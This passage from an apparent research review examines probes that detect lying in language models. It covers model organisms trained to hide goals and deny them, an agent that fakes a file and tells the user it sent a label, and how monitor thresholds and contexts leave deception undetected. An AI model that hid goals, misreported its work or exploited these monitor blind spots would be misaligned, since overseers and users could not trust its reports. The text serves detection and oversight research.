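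On five of the eight organisms, a probe trained on ordinary lies had an AUC between 0.904 and 0.997 on lies about a goal the model had acquired in training, even though the probe's training data contained nothing about these goals. This is good evidence that an auditor can sometimes find the signal without knowing what the model is hiding.

But the model's own answer probabilities did about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908. These organisms had learned to deny their goals, but when asked, they still leaned slightly towards admitting the lie. Measuring that tendency requires only the model's next-word probabilities. On the two gender organisms, it was clearly better than the probe, so the network had information about the lie that the probe missed.

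The maths organism was the hardest for the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not believe it has the goal when someone merely asks about it. Its written reasoning tends to refer to having been trained to underperform, whereas a gender organism's reasoning states outright that the user is male. When they had the maths organism answer a maths question in its usual way before asking about the goal, the probe's AUC on its denial rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They conclude that the probe works once the model has the belief in mind. But the maths answer also puts evidence of the behaviour into the transcript, and a denial that conflicts with the transcript is the kind of lie the probe was built to catch. The improvement may be due as much to that conflict as to any hidden belief.

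The researchers tested their probes on political censorship, where nobody had implanted a lie for the experiment. They asked models developed in China 90 sensitive questions, and a judge model from Anthropic picked out the most clearly false and most clearly truthful answers. All the probes had an AUC of at least 0.98 except on the smallest model. The test was easier than real monitoring would be, because the researchers left out the 81% to 92% of answers that fell in between.

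FIBS consists mostly of artificial conversations. FAR.AI, where Hollinsworth and several of the others work, has since introduced *SynthDeception* (2026), a dataset of more realistic scenarios in which an agent works in many fields. FAR.AI used it to test probes trained on either dataset.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two probes on the seven organisms common to both, and found a median AUC of 0.94 for their axial probe and 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. The obvious explanation for the gap is that the axial probe reads many layers and tokens, while the other reads one layer at one token. To check this, they trained ordinary linear probes on FIBS, each reading one layer at one token, and got median AUCs between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer.

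The simpler probe lost 0.09 of the 0.19 advantage at the best layer and all of it at the worst. The remaining difference, up to about 0.11, must come from something else, and the researchers did not separate the possible causes. Training data is a good candidate. The "did you lie?" probe was trained only on lies about which country a famous city is in, whereas FIBS combines 28 collections of transcripts. The two studies also used different questions and different honest answers for comparison, and the earlier result is an average over two versions of Qwen.

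Reading more of the network doesn't always help. When the researchers removed the reasoning and added the question about truthfulness, the average of six linear probes, which read only one token, had a median AUC of 0.90, almost the same as the axial probe's 0.91. In this test, a few directions read at the right token were enough, which is encouraging for people who want simple detectors.

The comparison that produced 0.94 also left the organism's reasoning in place, so the organism had usually just written that it had a goal to conceal. On the gender organisms, the axial probe averaged 0.95 in that comparison, but 0.81 and 0.83 in the test without reasoning. The reasoning may not explain the whole drop, because other details also changed between the two tests. Still, 0.94 is probably too high for a model that hides its goal without writing about it.

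The disagreement also looks smaller on a common scale. In the test without reasoning, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies while flagging at most 2% of honest denials. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about (0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 0.69, not far above the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues reported. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different tests with different ways of setting the threshold. Still, comparing the newer probes' AUC above 0.9 with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 overstates how much they have gained.

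### One line in the prompt

The Bird Labs organism, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves, shows how a probe can work almost perfectly after retraining and still mislead an audit. The model's instructions end with a line saying whether the user is an enterprise customer or a free user. With enterprise customers, it steers questions about graphics processors towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents them, and denies doing so. With free users, it behaves like the original model. In tests, it recommended Bird Labs on 158 of 159 relevant questions from enterprise customers and on none of the 159 from free users.

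The model denies having the goal to everyone. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of these denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to users with free accounts. An auditor with a free account would see almost no alarms from the probe, even though the model was misleading its paying customers.

Whether the probe made a mistake depends on whose beliefs it is judged against. The researchers suggest that the enterprise line and the free line bring out two personas, and that the free persona doesn't believe it has a hidden goal. If so, its denial is sincere and the probe was right not to react. The signal would still mean "this speaker believes the statement is false", but the speaker would be different. Lampinen and colleagues proposed something similar for the chakras conversation.

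However, calling the free persona sincere is an interpretation. Even with a free account, the probe tended to score denials of the Bird Labs goal higher than denials of other goals (AUC 0.745). That could be a faint trace of the goal or an effect of asking about a different topic. The topic can't explain the enterprise result, because the probe also separated this organism's Bird Labs denials from the same denials by an organism without the goal (AUC 0.995).

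An auditor who only talked to the model from a free account would also have found nothing wrong. With or without probes, auditors need to test the model in the context where the goal matters. Probes are of limited help in finding that context because they can only measure the persona that is answering. For the same reason, Hollinsworth and colleagues think ambitious pre-release audits with probes will depend on a better understanding of personas.

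### What the researchers refitted

Neither study tested whether a signal is stable, because both Cooney and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained separate probes for each organism. Each of Hollinsworth and colleagues' organisms is the original Qwen model plus an adapter, a comparatively small set of changes to its weights. For each organism, they ran the FIBS transcripts through the model with its adapter in place and trained a new probe on the resulting activations. The new probes recovered the signal in most of the organisms, but the old probe might have worked just as well or failed completely.

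A side experiment with an activation oracle trained only on the original Qwen model comes closest to testing stability. The researchers gave the oracle activations from each organism and asked whether the assistant had responded truthfully. Its median AUC was 0.94, slightly better than that of the refitted probes. Some of the activation patterns associated with lying must therefore stay similar enough after retraining for an oracle trained only on the original model to detect them.

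That isn't yet evidence for a stable direction. The oracle takes input from all 64 layers at every token, and it is itself a language model, so it may still work after changes that would make a simple probe fail. It could detect a lie from a broad pattern of relations, as Churchland's view would allow, even if every single direction had moved. An adapter also changes a model less than a full round of post-training might.

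Researchers could easily test this directly with the same materials by fitting a linear probe to the original model, applying it unchanged to each organism, and comparing it with the refitted probe on the same denials. If the old probe has a good AUC but catches few lies at its old threshold, the auditor only needs to reset the threshold. If its AUC is poor and the new probe's is good, the direction has moved. Until someone runs this test, the safe policy is to refit a probe and reset its threshold after every update. FIBS makes this fairly easy for anyone who has the model's weights.

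A refitted probe still depends on how well its examples match the lies that matter. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a system that uses a lie detector during training to choose which of a model's responses trusted reviewers should check. Undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but the method was brittle when the detector's training data differed from the data used to fine-tune the model. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector unreliable, and none of the eight hidden-goal organisms had been trained against a detector.

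## How reliable must a detector be, and can its reliability be checked?

A lie detector with an AUC of 0.95 may be reliable enough for one use but far too weak for another. Cooney, Africa and Irving, whose detectors lost much of their accuracy on models trained to lie, distinguish two hopes for such tools. Under the weak hope, a detector is one tool among many. Moderate evidence is enough, and the detector can be useful even if it picks up general misbehaviour rather than lying. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is being honest. For example, it could support the claim that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

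Cooney and colleagues see reasons to look for harmful behaviour and reasons to look for evidence of what a model believes. People ultimately want to prevent harm, and they can look for harmful behaviour without settling what a model believes. A model might also have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it, so even a perfect lie detector would miss it. But the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goal in many contexts, because otherwise they couldn't follow a coherent plan from one conversation to the next. Evidence about beliefs may also be more informative than a single bad action, because the action could be a mistake that the model is unlikely to repeat.

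Monitoring mostly needs only the weak hope to be true, since a person can check each alarm. An auditor who clears a model because a detector raised no alarm needs the strong hope to be true. But an auditor who uses a probe only to choose which transcripts to read relies on the weak hope, and a monitor that is an agent's only safeguard has to be far more reliable than one that backs up other checks.

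### From a good score to a useful alarm

The benchmark *AgentDecept* shows that a detector can have a high AUC and still be far from useful as an alarm. It gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps and put pressure or obstacles in their way. In one run, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it, and told the user it had sent the printable label. A language model compared the agents' reports with the record of what they had seen and done, and labelled explicit false claims as falsification.

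The researchers then trained a probe to detect falsification and tested it on 37 runs that contained it and 295 that did not. The AUC was 0.979, but the share of deceptive runs that the probe caught depended heavily on the threshold:

| False-positive rate on neutral turns | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

With only 37 deceptive runs, these percentages are rough. The two columns also use different units, with false alarms counted per turn and catches per run. The average run had 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 2% rate per turn would produce at least one in about 28% of honest runs of that length (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

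The researchers replayed transcripts from Gemini models through GLM-4.7-Flash and recorded GLM's activations, so the probe measured how GLM processes another model's false report. The result supports using a probe to help read transcripts, but it is weak evidence about what happens inside a model while it deceives.

To see what such figures mean for a monitor, suppose that every item is a single turn, and that the probe catches 56.8% of deceptive items and flags 2% of honest ones. If 1 in 1,000 items is deceptive, then 100,000 items include 100 deceptive ones, of which the probe catches about 57. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 honest items. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

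56.8 / (56.8 + 1,998) ≈ 2.8%

Under the weak hope, this is a good result. Someone who read all the flagged items would find about 57 deceptions, compared with about two in the same number of items chosen at random. But about 35 of every 36 alarms would be false, so an alarm alone would be poor grounds for shutting a model down. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because at a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe would catch 19 deceptive items and flag 999 honest ones, so about 53 of every 54 alarms would be false.

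The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common deception is. Under the benchmark's deliberate pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived the user in about 25% of the runs the judge could decide. If 25% of items were deceptive, about 90% of the same probe's alarms would be real.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a more extreme gap between AUC and alarm performance. The monitors predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, which isn't deception but raises the same statistical problem. One monitor had an AUC of 0.922, but when Gao set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

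Gao also shows why evaluators have to decide what counts as one case. A false-positive rate of 5% per attempt becomes 40% per task if a task involves ten independent attempts. Mixing up two kinds of case seems to have inflated a well-known result for deception probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reportedly caught 96% of lies in role-playing scenarios at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classified whole replies by their average score. When they set the threshold using whole replies, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

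Checking a false-alarm rate is fairly easy in principle. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold at the highest score among m honest tasks. If more than a share α of all honest tasks would score above that threshold, the evaluator was lucky not to have drawn any of them, and the chance of such luck is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this chance below 5%, the evaluator needs

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires 59 independent honest tasks, and guaranteeing 1% requires 299. These tasks don't measure how many lies the detector will catch. The guarantee also assumes that later tasks come from the same population as the test tasks, which can be false even within one benchmark. Gao set a threshold for at most 10% false alarms, but it produced 18.7% on new tasks given to the same model. Chance would produce such a discrepancy only about 0.2% of the time.

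### What a silent detector shows

An auditor usually wants to know what to conclude when the detector doesn't fire. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% belief that a model is deceptive, asks it a question that a deceptive model would answer with a lie, and gets no alarm. With the same error rates as before, a lie produces silence 43.2% of the time and an honest answer 98% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the auditor's belief should fall to

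(0.10 × 0.432) / (0.10 × 0.432 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 4.7%

This seems to meet the 95% standard in the strong hope, but only because the auditor was already 90% sure that the model was honest. An auditor who started at 50% would still think there was a 31% chance that the model was deceptive.

More readings look like an easy solution. If each reading had an independent chance of catching the lie, five silent readings would take the first auditor from 10% to about 0.2%. But if the same unseen context silences all of them, the readings aren't independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a deceptive model is in a context where the probe can't tell its lies from honest answers, and that the probe catches enough lies elsewhere to keep the overall rate at 56.8%. The first silent reading still lowers the auditor's belief to 4.7%. After five, however, the belief is about 2.2%, and another hundred would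 leave it there:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

At this point the auditor has nearly ruled out the kind of deception that the probe can detect, but has learned nothing about the kind it misses. The Bird Labs model is a similar case, since the probe caught most of its denials to enterprise customers but almost none of its denials to free users. An auditor with a free account could ask the question a hundred times and be no closer to finding the problem. To make progress, the auditor would have to change the context, and may not know which change matters.

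The 20% in this example is also invented. A real auditor would have to estimate it, which requires examples of the deceptions the detector misses.

### Why good test cases are scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector for strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The examples must be cases that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

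Much deceptive behaviour isn't strategic. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without thinking about what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs does think about what the opponent believes, and would act differently if the opponent seemed suspicious. Models trained to misbehave on a trigger may be more like the dog. If so, Anthropic's success in detecting sleeper agents with a probe may be weak evidence that probes can detect a model that plans its lies. Researchers can try to tell the two kinds of deception apart by changing what the target of the deception seems to know and checking whether the model adapts, but they have to investigate each behaviour separately.

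Another problem is that many tests give the model a fictional reason to lie, and a model that treats the exchange as fiction may not be trying to fool anyone. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that there had not, which the benchmark counts as dishonest, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

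A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. So "I am Qwen" may have been a sincere mistake, although a researcher who compared it with Gemini's usual answer would have labelled it a lie.

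Labels can also be wrong because the official answers they rely on are wrong. One dataset labels a model's wrong answer to a question about dangerous science as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in a harmless setting. When Cooney and colleagues checked this dataset, an automated checker disputed the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If the checker was right, a perfect lie detector could appear to miss up to 34% of the labelled lies.

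Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the shortage. Researchers could look for knowing falsehoods, which are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but they would still have to establish what the model believed and decide whether fiction counts. They could use cases in which the model writes down its plan to deceive. Those cases are usually easy to label, but a detector might rely on recognising the written plan and miss deception when the model doesn't write one. Researchers could also train a false belief into a model, but they would have to check that the model really adopted it, which is harder if the model has also learned to hide the belief.

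Agents working on realistic tasks are more promising, since their actions can contradict their words. *AgentDecept* uses this kind of evidence, but its labels concern what an agent reported, not what it intended. These contradictions often have innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings. Smith and colleagues think detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. But they argue that nobody could show this without the missing examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would want such evidence before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

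Smith and colleagues expect that people could identify strategic deception in AI systems, as biologists have in some animals. But they think language models are harder to study. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from what it does, whereas a model's goals are uncertain and its apparent beliefs shift easily with the prompt.

### The circularity of verifying beliefs

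Testing a detector against the strong hope is circular. The test needs models that say one thing and believe another, but showing that a model does this is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method has already exposed, and a detector could do well on it while missing lies that other methods also miss.

Despite this circularity, a detector can be tested if a different method establishes what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues used French translations to establish what their gender organisms believed about the user, and tested their detectors on the organisms' denials. This is reasonable evidence that a detector can find a lie without being shown the belief. But the lies in this test may have been unusually easy to detect. Cooney and colleagues point out that a belief one method can reveal may also be easier for other methods to detect,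 and that nobody knows how much easier.

Asking the model doesn't provide an independent check. An unmodified Llama 3.3 70B gave false confessions in response to 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, including that it had a hidden objective.

A capable model could also deliberately undermine the test. If it recognised that researchers were testing a lie detector, it could tell clumsy lies then and save subtler ones for later. Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this. They suggest competitions in which one team trains models to evade a detector and another tries to catch them, but the first team would have to put at least as much pressure on its models as a leading model faces in training.

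The weak hope largely avoids the circularity, because to test whether a detector helps catch bad behaviour, researchers only have to show that the behaviour occurred. The agent with the return label sent a file that it had written itself, and researchers can confirm this from the execution record without knowing what the agent believed. They can therefore already measure how useful a detector is for monitoring known kinds of misbehaviour. Cooney and colleagues judge the weak hope plausible and the strong one far beyond current methods.

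### What a validation set certifies

The strong hope is even harder to meet if a feature's identity depends on the rest of the network. Researchers who verify that a pattern of activity is a deception feature can then rely on that result only while the rest of the network produces and uses the pattern in much the same way, whereas they could trust a pattern that was a deception feature in itself wherever it appeared. A validation set, the labelled cases used to check a detector, therefore shows how reliable the detector is only in contexts and networks like those tested. Researchers can use it to show that δ is small in those contexts, but not that ε, the probability of an exceptional context, will stay small when the detector is in use.

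Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives an example of two detectors that pass the same validation and then disagree. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, either 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could therefore be detecting either one, and testing it on more of those conversations would not show which.

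Jayabahu trained a Gemma model with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. With rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the true value. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals, which means it ranked almost every pair of cases the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The low score therefore didn't mean the model had lost or hidden the information, although the second probe may have been reading a copy of the value stated in the prompt.

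In another version, Jayabahu instructed a Llama model to deceive rivals. Two probes were each 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the probe refitted to the exact prompt in use had an AUC of 0.080, while the one from a different prompt had an AUC of 0.986. Refitting a probe can thus make it worse if the new examples are all honest.

A probe with an ambiguous training set could produce Jayabahu's result even if every direction had one permanent meaning. In that case, adding conversations with rivals to the training set would permanently remove the ambiguity. But if features are relational, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation might still fail in a third. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe became much better at detecting the maths organism's denials when the previous turn contained one of the organism's maths answers, so a test in either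 kind of conversation measures the probe's reliability only in that kind.

A certificate could cover more cases if deception always required the same internal mechanism. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that even a very advanced system would have to use to deceive. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought written reasoning came close to being such a mechanism, because models struggled to carry out complicated deceptions without it. The institute's more recent tests suggest that models depend on it less and less. Smith and colleagues also describe an extreme case with no shared mechanism, a system that looks up every reply in an enormous table. Some replies might look like strategic lies, but nothing inside the table would mark them as such. Nobody could build a table that large, but a real model might still use largely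 separate mechanisms for different deceptions.

### Other audits also rely on samples

Defenders of local detectors can reply that every kind of audit generalises from a sample. For behavioural audits, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a version of this. Suppose a trigger for harmful behaviour appears in a share t of test conversations and a larger share u of real ones, and the model behaves like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent. If an auditor draws m test conversations at random and sees only the outputs, then for any method of estimating the risk there is some model on which its expected error is at least

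(uL / 4) × (1 − t)ᵐ

where L is how much more harm the model does when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a trigger in 1 in 10,000 test conversations and 20% of real ones, 2,100 tests and L = 1, the error is at least 4 percentage points. Auditors who choose their own tests face a much weaker limit, unless the trigger works like a cryptographic key that they have no practical way to guess.

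Circuit tracing also depends on the samples used. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined how the small model GPT-2 handles one grammatical task when the prompts follow different templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. An auditor who used templates from only one group could have described those circuits correctly and still known almost nothing about how the model did the task with the other templates.

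This reply is right that it would be inconsistent to reject probes because their validation is limited and then trust a behavioural audit with the same limitation. But a silent probe is no better as evidence of honesty because other methods share this weakness. Srivastava also shows that an evaluator who can look inside the model could estimate its risk accurately, but the proof assumes that the evaluator has samples from real use and knows the probe's error rates. A monitor gets the samples automatically, but a validation set may not provide the error rates when the context changes.

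Combining methods helps most when they fail in different contexts. With the Bird Labs model, a behavioural test and a probe run from a free account would both miss the hidden goal, so the second result would add very little to the first.
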